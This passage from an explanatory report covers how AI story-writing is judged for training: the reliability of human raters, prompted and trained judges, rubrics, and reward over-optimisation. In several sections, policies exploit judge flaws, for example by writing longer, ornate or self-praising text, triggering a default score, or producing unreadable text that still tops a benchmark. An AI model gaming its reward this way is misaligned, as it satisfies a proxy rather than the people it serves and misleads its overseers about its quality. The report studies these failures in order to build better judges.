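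*Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) compared how 10 published writers and 106 students rated 203 stories, which other students had each written in ten minutes. The researchers measured each panel's consistency with coefficient alpha, which estimates how closely the panel's average ratings would match those of another panel of the same kind and size. Alpha was 0.92 for both panels, but the student panel was about ten times as large. For a panel of ten students, the estimated alpha was only 0.53. The two panels' average ratings correlated at 0.71.

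Other results are less encouraging. *Relationships among creativity indices* reports that five experts who rated haiku agreed so little (below 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect) that the researchers dropped the ratings from their analysis. If other researchers do the same, published figures will make experts look more consistent than they are. Haiying Long's review of 84 studies, which the University of Kansas describes in *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid*, found that researchers apply the technique in widely varying ways and do not necessarily establish its validity. *A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) also notes that procedural choices affect the technique's reliability.

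The method is also circular. If expert consensus defines creativity, agreement among experts cannot show that they are right. Supporters of the method accept that later generations may overturn a panel's verdict, and claim only that it is the best judgement available at the time.

### What averaging can and cannot fix

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with the size of a panel:

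r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater, meaning the typical correlation between two raters' scores, and r_k is the reliability of the average of k raters. If r is 0.3, r_k is 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81, with ten raters. With thirty raters it is 0.93, so the later raters add much less reliability.

Applying the formula in reverse gives a reliability of about 0.55 for one expert in the short-story test and about 0.10 for one student. The formula also allows a rough comparison in the MFA study, if kappa is used in place of r. For the passages written from instructions and samples, the combined judgments of the three MFA-trained readers assigned to each pair have a reliability of about 0.68, and those of the 19 general readers who judged the same pairs about 0.62. A crowd can therefore be nearly as consistent as a few experts, but it takes many more readings. Ten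 readings of each story would raise the earlier estimate for a training run from 33,000 hours to 330,000.

Readers' reliability also limits how well any automated judge can appear to do. A perfect judge would correlate at about 0.55 (the square root of 0.3) with a single reader whose reliability is 0.3, and at about 0.90 with the average of ten such readers. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) adds this context to the finding in *Art or Artifice?* that early models' verdicts had almost no correlation with the experts'. Moderate agreement among the experts lowers the highest correlation a model could reach, but not close to zero, so those models were poor judges.

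Averaging does not remove a shared bias, as with the 25 readers who all overrated ornate prose. Suppose that quality accounts for 20 per cent of the variation in each reader's scores, a shared fondness for ornate prose for 10 per cent, and individual quirks for the remaining 70. Two readers' scores then correlate at 0.3, because both reflect the quality and the shared bias. Ten readers reach a reliability of 0.81, as before, but the formula includes the shared bias in that reliability. If ornateness is unrelated to quality, the ten readers' average correlates with quality at only about 0.74, and adding more readers cannot raise that above 0.82.

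Two groups of judges can each produce reliable average ratings and still disagree with each other. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), ten published poets and 106 students rated about 200 short science-fiction poems. The reliability of the average rating was 0.94 for the students and 0.83 for the poets. If both groups had been measuring the same thing with random error, their averages would have correlated at about 0.88, but the actual correlation was 0.22. Adding more students would not have closed the gap, because the students as a group were responding to something different from what the poets valued.

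Kaufman, Baer and Cole suggest that students agree with experts more about stories than about poems because more students read fiction than poetry. By that reasoning, lay readers would agree with experts even less about safety research, which few of them read.

Experts and novices may share a bias toward longer stories. Johnson, Kaufman and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, analysed 179 very short stories that five people had rated for creativity. Among stories with similar vocabulary and readability, those one standard deviation longer scored about 0.57 standard deviations higher. The difference fell to 0.31 after also controlling for how widely each story's ideas ranged. Longer stories have room for more invention, so some of the remaining effect may be deserved. A policy trained on such ratings would still learn to write longer stories, and it could learn to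 exploit other habits of its readers.

### Carelessness, knowledge and taste

Readers can disagree about a story because one is careless, because they know different things, or because they have different tastes. A careless reader might skim the last page and miss who fired the gun, and a reader who lacks knowledge might take a parody for a clumsy original. Both have made errors. But two attentive readers who understand a story equally well can disagree about whether its open ending is a strength without either being wrong.

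A kappa of 0.08 could come from careless reading, differences in taste or missing knowledge. To help separate these causes, researchers can show readers the same pair again a few weeks later, with the order reversed. Careless readers will often contradict their first verdict, but taste should be fairly stable. If the verdicts are stable, researchers can supply the missing knowledge, for example by naming the book that a parody mocks, and see who changes their mind.

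Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon attribute the low agreement among general readers to diverse tastes. They also required a short explanation of each choice, which discourages careless answers. This protects less than it used to, because workers can now have a language model write the explanation. *Art or Artifice?* cites an estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on crowdsourcing platforms used language models to complete their tasks, so some of the judgements collected as human taste may come from chatbots.

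Differences in knowledge can also be hard to separate from differences in taste. MFA-trained readers marked down passages that AI-detection software could recognise, partly because of their clichés, but general readers did not. A phrase seems stale only to someone who has read it many times, so general readers might change their verdict if they read more widely. It is hard to say whether that would correct a mistake or replace one taste with another.

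People can agree about a quality even when it is hard to put into words. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one language model could convey about 1,200 concepts to another. Some concepts, such as comic voice, seem likely to remain hard to convey even for much stronger models. Yet people agree at least moderately on 76 per cent of the concepts that models struggle to convey. Two readers who both recognise a comic voice may still disagree about which story is better, because one cares more about plot.

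In a safety assessment, taste bears on how much risk is acceptable but not on whether the system has a hidden objective.

### Whose taste to train on

The simplest way to handle differences of taste is to ignore them and train on the average or majority verdict. Suppose half the readers give a lyrical story 90 points and the other half give it 30, while everyone gives a conventional story 65. The averages are 60 and 65, so training makes the conventional story more likely, even though half the readers much prefer the lyrical one. Over many rounds, the policy may stop writing lyrical stories altogether. A majority vote also counts a slight preference as much as a strong one.

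A developer can instead rely on experts. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for fiction on more than 4,000 pairs of stories labelled by professional screenwriters. Experts probably make fewer mistakes from lack of knowledge than a random crowd, and their standards are likely to be more alike. But the policy then learns one profession's taste. The MFA-trained readers all lived in the United States and came from similar programmes, so some of their agreement may reflect what those programmes teach. They also rejected the AI passages written from instructions and samples, which most general readers preferred.

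Cheaper judges can also learn to apply experts' standards. Kaufman, Baer and Cole describe a small study in which people with psychology backgrounds rated 20 drawings after a brief training exercise. Their ratings correlated with artists' ratings at 0.87 for quality and 0.90 for creativity. This saves money but still relies on the artists' taste as the standard.

Modelling each reader separately, as Marco and colleagues did, would let a policy write lyrical stories for readers who want them. But such models need far more data from each person than most studies collect. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, for example, obtained about 18 judgements per general reader. Grouping similar readers reduces the data needed from each person but hides differences within each group. A personal model also learns its reader's errors, so someone who usually misses irony will get stories without irony. Because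 it learns from past choices, it may also undervalue a book that the reader would have come to love.

### What audiences do afterwards

Sales, rereading and player retention (the share of players who return to a game after, say, a month) measure what people do with a finished work, which may differ from what they say about it. This evidence takes time to collect. A training run of 200 rounds, with a 30-day wait for retention figures in each round, would take more than 16 years. Players can rate their enjoyment straight after a session, but this brings back the problem of people disagreeing in their ratings.

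Many things besides quality affect how audiences behave. People usually buy a book before reading it, so sales depend on the cover, the price and the author's name. Rereading is better evidence, but most readers never return to most books. A game may keep its players through daily rewards or because their friends play it. Online votes come in faster, but *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) had to correct Reddit votes on stories for how long each story had been online and for a tendency of longer stories to win.

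Even a large preference in a blind test may not predict what people would buy. The readers in the MFA study did not know which passages came from AI, and Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon leave open whether readers would still choose the AI passages if they were labelled. They add that people might buy AI writing anyway if it were cheap enough, in which case sales would overstate how much readers liked the prose.

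A publisher could remove some of these confounds by randomly giving each reader one of two stories, under the same title and cover, and recording how many readers finish each story and how many ask for another by the same author. This would still take weeks, which is too slow for scoring each round of training but fast enough for occasionally checking the judge that does the scoring.

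## Language models, reward models and rubrics as judges

Since people can't read every story in a training run, developers automate the judging. They can prompt a language model to judge, train a reward model on people's choices, train a model to reason before it gives a verdict, or write a rubric for a model to apply. The method affects how closely the scores follow readers' preferences and whether developers can find out why a story scored well.

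### A language model with instructions

The simplest judge is a general-purpose language model prompted with the writing assignment, one or two stories, and instructions on what to look for and how to format the answer. The model usually writes a short assessment, then scores the story or, if there are two, picks the better one. A program then extracts the verdict. The model judges by the instructions and by what it learned about writing in training.

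Fein and colleagues measured how well such judges predict readers' choices. Their dataset, LitBench, pairs stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to short prompts and readers vote for those they like. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt and have at least ten votes. The winner was posted later but has clearly more votes, so its lead can't be explained by more time online. The test set has 2,480 pairs posted from 2023 onwards, and the training set has 43,827 older pairs.

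The researchers wrote several prompts, kept the one that worked best for each family of models, and showed the models each pair in both orders. The best judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 70 per cent, and three small open models scored between 58 and 66. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

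The votes also reflect one forum's taste. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke. In some of their prompts, they asked the judge which story would get more votes on Reddit, which is a different question from which story is better.

### A reward model trained on choices

A preference-trained reward model reads the assignment and one story. To build one, developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, r, instead of the next word, and train it on pairs in which people have picked a winner. The usual training method relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

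P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the model gives story A a score of 1.2 and story B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a reader prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73 per cent. Training reduces the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the reader's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reader chose A and 1.31 if the reader chose B, and training changes the model more in the second case.

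Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The formula also places every story on a single scale, so two stories get equal scores whether readers are evenly split between them or nobody can tell them apart.

Fein and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way. It agreed with the votes on 78 per cent of the test pairs, five percentage points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger model.

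That advantage may not extend to stories that a policy writes. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the reward model to pick the best and worst of each set. Between 10 and 13 crowdworkers compared the two stories in each pair, and they preferred the one the reward model had ranked best only 56.4 per cent of the time. This may be partly because general readers agree little with one another, as the comparison with MFA-trained readers showed.

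Fein and colleagues also tested their best reward model on five sets of pairs from other researchers, which are mostly AI-written text and edited drafts. Its accuracy was between 47 and 54 per cent on four sets and 67 per cent on the fifth. A policy's stories are also AI-written, so a judge's accuracy on human-written pairs probably overstates how useful the judge is in training.

### Reasoning before the verdict

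A generative reward model usually reads the assignment and two stories, writes an analysis, and ends with a verdict or a pair of scores. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning on pairs that humans have already judged, with a reward of +1 when its verdict matches the human choice and −1 when it doesn't. This makes judging a verifiable task, although the verification is only as good as the human labels.

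Two studies of fiction had conflicting results on whether the written reasoning helps. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human choices in its own study.

| Type of judge | Fein and colleagues (Reddit votes) | Li and colleagues (screenwriters) |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompted model | 73% | 62% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 78% | 54% |
| Generative, verdict only | 78% | not tested |
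| Generative, with reasoning | 72% | 68% |

Li and colleagues tested their judges on 500 pairs of story continuations, which the screenwriters compared after reading the characters, the plot so far and an outline. The two teams also used different methods to teach their judges to reason. Fein and colleagues trained their judge to imitate explanations from GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also started with imitation, which brought their largest judge to 63 per cent, but then added reinforcement learning, which raised it to 68 per cent. Reasoning may help only if training favours the reasoning that leads to the right verdict.

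Their Bradley-Terry model is a weak baseline, however. It did barely better than guessing, which usually scores between 46 and 54 per cent on 500 pairs. It is also unclear whose preferences the judges learned. According to the main text, screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs, but according to an appendix, the training preferences came from models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, combined with some human judgements.

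Li and colleagues then used the generative judge to train a story-writing model. Human readers preferred its stories 62.7 per cent of the time to those of a version trained in the same way but with the Bradley-Terry model as the judge. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model, its stories won 59.1 per cent of comparisons and lost 25.4 per cent, with the rest tied.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative judge built at the technology company Alibaba for Chinese writing tasks. The judge reads two texts, writes criteria suited to that pair, criticises both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. To train a policy, the researchers needed a reward for each of the 16 texts in a group, and judging every pair would take 120 comparisons. They instead picked one of the 16 at random as a reference and compared the others with it. A text earned +1 if it beat the reference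 and −1 if it didn't. The reference comes from the policy's own current output, so it improves as the policy does. If the reference was unusually good or bad, nearly every text got the same reward, so the researchers dropped groups in which 13 or more of the 16 rewards were the same.

The generative judge matched human preferences on only 57.5 per cent of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7 per cent for a conventional reward model trained on far more data. Yet the policy trained with the generative judge scored 3.84 on the team's own test set, compared with 2.83 for the policy trained with the conventional reward model and 1.23 for the untrained model. These scores come from another reward model, which the team fitted to human preferences on that test set. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is thus an imperfect guide to how useful a judge will be in training, though the two runs also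 used different training algorithms.

The human evaluation, which used a stronger starting model and 166 prompts, is less decisive. Evaluators rated the texts of the model trained with the generative judge better than the starting model's on 47 prompts and worse on 13, with the rest tied. Compared with a version trained with the conventional reward model, its texts were rated better on 28 prompts and worse on 18. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

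### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric breaks the overall judgement into criteria. The judge, usually a language model, reads the assignment, the story and the list, and decides for each criterion whether the story meets it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the score as a weighted sum:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here c is 1 if the story meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is that criterion's weight. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula gives the same score as a verifier.

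Suppose the assignment is to open a story about a lighthouse, and the policy writes this:

> The lamp had run itself since March, but Ines still climbed the stairs at dusk with two cups of tea. She drank hers looking at the water. When the other had gone cold she poured it over the rail, and carried both cups down.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes place at a lighthouse | 3 | Yes |
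| Names the main character | 1 | Yes |
| Includes a concrete physical detail | 2 | Yes |
| States a problem that the main character faces | 3 | No |
| Avoids stock phrases | 1 | Yes |

The opening earns 7 of 10 points, or 0.7. But its best feature is the second cup, which lets the reader infer that someone used to share the watch with Ines and no longer does. No criterion rewards this, and the fourth counts against it. Adding the sentence "Since Tomas drowned, Ines had been lonely" would raise the score to 1.0 and spoil the effect. The developer could add a criterion for leaving something important unsaid, but some good stories leave nothing important unsaid, and the judge would still have to tell an omission that adds meaning from one that doesn't.

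### Where the criteria come from

Some developers pay people to write the criteria. For *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), annotators wrote weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, averaging 10.4 for general requests and 18.0 for expert problems in science and mathematics. Others derive criteria from examples. Ye and Benton show a model stories that both an expert and a weaker judge have scored, then ask it for a rubric that would help the weaker judge rank stories as the expert does. *POLARIS* (2026) uses a story rubric with three negative criteria, which its developers found by comparing AI-written stories with human ones. One criterion penalises predictable plots and clichés.

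Models that write rubrics sometimes add requirements that the prompt didn't ask for. *C2* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics that better distinguish good responses from bad ones. The researchers then checked 80 rubrics from the trained model and 80 from the untrained one, without knowing which were which. The share with such added requirements rose from 12.5 per cent before training to 18.8 per cent after. A rubric can better separate two responses by adding a requirement that only one of them meets, even if the requirement doesn't matter.

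Details of the software can also affect the score. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a program adds up the judge's points for each criterion and divides by the maximum. If the judge's answer contains no valid scores, the story gets 0.4 by default. In a group where most stories earn 0.3, a story that causes the judge to return no valid scores would get an above-average reward.

### Training with rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues, who worked at the data company Scale AI, tested rubrics in medicine and science. A language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer to work from. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that uses doctors' criteria. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the training responses in one of several ways:

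| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question only, score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the reference answer, which is a problem for fiction because no single story is the right answer to a prompt. HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, so models trained with rubrics have an advantage on it. But these models also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, so they learned more than how to satisfy a rubric.

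For the rubrics in that table, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than a weighted sum of separate verdicts. Criteria specific to each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional did no harm (38.8 per cent without them, 37.2 with them). However, nobody can see which criteria produced an overall score.

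Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had a model judge its own work. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a critic, also based on K2, that compares the model's responses in pairs. Its core criteria cover clarity, natural conversation and objectivity. Other rules forbid opening with a compliment or explaining why the response is good. Human annotators supply criteria for particular tasks. Moonshot keeps training the critic on tasks with verifiers and expects the improvement in its judgement to carry over to subjective work, so the method depends on the same kind of transfer as the plan to train mainly on checkable tasks.

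Moonshot's K2 won 85 per cent of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with AI judges, but that result reflects all of its training, not just the critic's feedback. Moonshot acknowledges that the critic may favour confident answers, because its rules penalise hedging and its criteria favour a single clear recommendation. That bias would be a serious fault in a safety assessment, where the reader needs to know how uncertain the conclusion is.

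A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), finds that developers also combine rubrics with verifiers, for example to penalise faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two for open-ended work. A program checks requirements such as length. For each pair of responses, a language model lists how they differ, writes a new rubric of weighted criteria about those differences, and rates the first response against the second on each criterion from −2 to 2. A program then takes the weighted average of the ratings. If a criterion with weight 3 gets +1 and one with weight 1 gets −2, the result is (3 − 2) / 4 = 0.25 in favour of the first response.

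On RewardBench 2, which tests judges on chat, reasoning and safety, this method was right 90.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 86.2 per cent when the model had to write its criteria before seeing the responses, and to 86.1 per cent when it scored each response separately. A policy trained with the full method averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for one trained with a conventional reward model, but scored a point lower on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence.

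The most direct evidence for fiction comes from *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which first tested whether a small model can judge stories better than it writes them. The model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared them in pairs and picked a winner. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, preferred the winners to single unselected stories more than half the time, and did so more often when the small model had more stories to choose from.

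They then trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, because policies trained on a fixed rubric soon stop improving. For each criterion, a story's reward is the share of the other stories in its group that it beats. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest. In a group of eight, a story that beats five of the other seven on the newest criterion and an average of three on the older ones gets 0.5 × 5/7 + 0.5 × 3/7, or 0.57.

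Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5 per cent of comparisons. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 is the judge, the trained model's win rate was 73.9 per cent, against 57.5 for a model trained with a fixed rubric. On another writing benchmark, the two methods scored 80.9 and 80.3 respectively, and the original model scored 77.0. A small model can therefore improve its fiction without a stronger judge, but its lead over the model trained with a fixed rubric depends heavily on the test.

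### Length and order of presentation

Fein and colleagues removed pairs of Reddit stories from their data until longer and shorter stories won equally often. Before that, the longer story had won 65 per cent of the pairs, so a judge that always chose it would have matched the votes as often as some language models do on the balanced test. A small reward model trained on unbalanced pairs reached only 70 per cent accuracy on the balanced test and strongly preferred longer stories. Balancing prevents a judge from scoring well by length alone, but it also removes any advantage that longer stories deserved.

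A simpler remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) instructs its judge to disregard length, formatting and writing style unless a criterion mentions them. That makes sense for factual answers, but style is much of what readers care about in fiction. Elaborate rubrics may add little to a judge's ability to ignore length and formatting. On RM-Bench, which tests this ability, the Open Rubric System scored 93.0 per cent and the best conventional reward model 92.8.

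In *Writing-Zero*, the policy trained with the conventional reward model wrote texts about 45 per cent longer than the policy trained with the pairwise judge did. It also added passages explaining how well it had met the request, and these were on average seven times as long as the other policy's. Moonshot's rule prohibits such passages.

Judges that compare two texts can also favour a text because of its position. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the higher score to the first text about 60 per cent of the time, although each text appeared equally often in both places. This would happen if position decided about 20 per cent of its verdicts, always in favour of the first text, and the rest were split evenly (0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6). Their own judge at first favoured the second text, but reinforcement learning on balanced pairs brought the share of verdicts for each position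 close to 50 per cent.

The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Fein and colleagues average the two results, and the Open Rubric System declares a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgments and leaves fewer pairs with a clear winner. When choosing examples for the imitation stage, Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in both orders and agreed with the human label. About 1,400 of more than 4,000 pairs met both conditions. The discarded pairs probably include many close ones, which a judge needs to learn to get right. Li and colleagues used the discarded pairs in the later reinforcement-learning stage.

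### Familiar prose and shared mistakes

Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests a bias that reversing the order of the two pieces can't remove. Researchers can measure this bias by comparing the judge's choices with those of readers who see the same pairs but aren't told who wrote each story. If a judge picks its own stories over human ones 70 per cent of the time and readers pick them 50 per cent of the time, the excess is 20 percentage points. The comparison with readers is necessary because the model's stories may be better.

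If a judge gives higher scores to writing in its own style, the stories in a group that are most typical of that style get the largest bonus, and training pushes the policy further toward it. The bonus cancels out only if it is the same for every story in the group. *POLARIS* adds one human-written story to every five from the policy, and a judge that underrates the human story would push the policy away from it. Using a judge from another developer helps only if its biases differ, and models trained on similar text may share many of them.

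Votes are especially likely to share mistakes when they all come from one judge. When Jia and colleagues took the majority of eight verdicts from their *Writing-Zero* judge, accuracy on creative writing rose only from 57.5 to 59.2 per cent. If the votes had been independent, each with a 57.5 per cent chance of being right, the majority would have been right about 66 per cent of the time. The judge evidently got many of the same pairs wrong each time, and more votes could not correct those errors.

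Different models can also make the same mistakes, which matters when developers use their agreement as a label. Li and colleagues added training pairs on which several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed. On the screenwriters' test, those two were right 60 and 62 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 37 per cent of pairs and both wrong on 15 per cent, so they would be right about 71 per cent of the time when they agreed (0.37/0.52). If their errors overlapped as much as possible, that figure would fall to 61 per cent, slightly below the better model's accuracy alone. Requiring the same verdict in both orders may raise these figures, but it can't remove a preference that the models share.

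Researchers can measure the overlap by counting how often two judges are wrong about the same pair. For these two models, a rate well above 15 per cent would indicate shared mistakes. A judge with different training can expose some of them. In *Writing-Zero*, the policy trained with the conventional reward model began to produce largely unreadable text, yet it scored highest of any model on WritingBench, a public benchmark. The reward model trained on the team's own human preference data scored it well below the policy trained with the pairwise judge.

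## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect judge

A policy learns whatever raises its score, including whatever the judge wrongly rewards. Early in training, real improvements and unwanted habits usually appear together. A model trained to write stories, for example, may become more coherent and also more ornate. Later, the easy improvements run out, and the score rises mostly through habits the judge overrates. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the judge's score, or proxy reward, still rises while real quality falls.

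### A curve with a peak

Researchers need a trusted score alongside the proxy to detect over-optimisation, and trusted human scores are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the small models while tracking the large model's score as the true reward. The experiment is dated, since the policies were versions of GPT-3, but later work still starts from its formula for over-optimisation.

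The formula relates true reward to how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output the trained policy writes, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over outputs. A divergence of 1 means that a typical output is about 2.7 times as probable as it was before training. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true reward under reinforcement learning follows

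true reward = d (a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data, and the starting policy's average reward is set to zero. The true reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the curve's slope, a − b − b log d, is zero and the reward equals b times d. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the peak comes at d = 2.7 with a true reward of 1.36. By d = 7.4 the policy is no better than when it started, though its proxy reward is far higher. In the experiments, a hardly changed with the size of the small reward model, so larger models helped by lowering b. With a still at 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak reward from 1.36 to 1.79.

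Over-optimisation can occur without training the policy. Gao and colleagues also had a fixed policy write n responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score. True reward again rose and then fell as n grew, this time following d (a − b d). They chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure true quality.

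More preference data helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues didn't find a formula for how true reward depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tries to find one. Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of policy and found that true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. That is mildly reassuring, but both policies were tiny by today's standards.

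Random error in the judge's scores isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A story that scores 20 points above average on the proxy then has an expected quality 10 points above average, and a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. Since true reward fell in the experiments, the judges must have made another kind of error. For example, judges that all overrate ornate prose would cause a fall if adding more ornament eventually made the stories worse.

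### When a flawed judge still helps

The curve shows where the peak was only after someone has measured true reward on both sides of it. Ye and Benton derive a condition that a developer can check for the current policy. The expected expert reward is the sum, over all the stories the policy might write, of each story's probability times the expert's score. A training step changes each probability by roughly η × the current probability × the proxy advantage, as in the approximation given earlier. Putting that change into the sum gives

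change in expert reward ≈ η × average of (expert score × proxy advantage)

In this example, an expert scores three equally likely stories at 40, 60 and 80, and two cheap judges each give the stories an average score of 60. The proxy advantages are in brackets.

| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's score | 40 | 60 | 80 | |
| Judge A | 50 (−10) | 70 (+10) | 60 (0) | +66.7 |
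| Judge B | 70 (+10) | 60 (0) | 50 (−10) | −133.3 |

With η at 0.005, one step on judge A's scores raises the expected expert score from 60 to 60.33, while one step on judge B's lowers it to 59.33. A step on the expert's own scores would raise it to 61.33. Judge A's scores help even though it ranks the wrong story first, because it ranks the worst story last. More generally, the expected expert score rises when the judge's advantages are positively correlated with the expert's across prompts. The correlation is 0.5 for judge A and −1 for judge B.

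In practice the condition is too optimistic. When Ye and Benton compared its predictions with their training runs on stories, it overwhelmingly predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. They suspect that losses come more suddenly than gains, because a policy can quickly collapse into incoherent or very long outputs. The formula also assumes that training can adjust each story's probability separately, but every update changes weights that affect all of the policy's stories. And the correlation declines as the policy moves away from the stories on which it was measured. Ye and Benton therefore treat the condition as a heuristic, most useful for choosing between judges built in the same way. Measuring the correlation cleanly takes about 1,000 scored outputs.

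### Training on a scarce expert's opinions

Ye and Benton's main experiment tested how far a few expert opinions can improve a weak judge. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, served as both the policy and the judge. As the policy, it wrote 1,000-word stories for 500 training prompts, each suggesting a topic in one to five words, and the researchers tested it on 150 other prompts. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each story and then gave a score out of 100. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

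Training directly on about 100,000 of Opus's scores raised the policy's average by 39 points. This gain defines the performance gap in the table. Training against the untrained judge, which had the same grading instructions as Opus, raised the average by only about three points before over-optimisation began.

| How the cheap judge learned from Opus | Stories Opus graded | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
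| No further training or guidance | Only for checking progress | 8% |
| Rubrics based on its critiques | About 3,000 in total | Up to 35% |
| Graded examples for each prompt | About 5,000 in total | About 35% |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores | 3,000 at first, 1,500 per update | About 80% |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores | 9,000 at first, 4,500 per update | About 80% |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores | 20,000 at first, 10,000 per update | 100% |
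| Fine-tuning on critiques alone | 3,000 at first, 1,500 per update | About 80% |
| Fine-tuning on scores alone | As many as in the 100% run | Over-optimised within 200 steps of every update |

For the rubric method, Opus wrote 20 candidate rubrics, each based on ten graded stories. The researchers kept the three that best matched Opus's scores on 800 other stories. After every 50 steps of training the policy, they had Opus grade 100 new stories. If the scores had clearly fallen, they collected new critiques and wrote new rubrics. They used most of the 3,000 gradings to choose rubrics and check for decline. Almost all of the improvement came before the first rewrite.

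Fine-tuning taught the judge to write a critique as Opus would and then give a score. A judge that learned only from Opus's scores agreed well with Opus after each update but soon lost that agreement, while one that learned only from the critiques did as well as one that learned from both. This is probably because a critique identifies the features that made a story good or bad. A judge trained only on scores can rely on anything that correlates with high scores, such as length.

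Updating the judge on fresh examples also mattered. Ye and Benton trained a new policy from scratch with the fine-tuned judge from each successive update. All the judges agreed with Opus about equally well on stories close to the untrained policy's. But policies trained with the earliest judge, which had been fine-tuned only on such stories, did not reach the full gain, while those trained with the later judges did. A judge's accuracy at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to how long it will remain useful.

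If human experts spent 20 minutes on each story, the smallest fine-tuning run would need 1,000 hours of their time to begin and 500 for each update, compared with the earlier estimate of 33,000 hours. Developers can't save much more by shrinking the first batch, because training on too few examples made the judge agree with Opus less than it did before fine-tuning.

Ye and Benton repeated the experiment with plans for alignment research. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed a first experiment for each of about 300 research proposals, with a copy of itself as the judge and Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The untrained judge recovered 39 per cent of the gap, and rubrics did no better. Fine-tuning recovered all of it with a tenth of the expert gradings. When over-optimisation occurred, it was more sudden than with stories. Opus graded the plans without anyone running the experiments, so a plan that looked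 sound could score highly even if it would not have produced a useful result.

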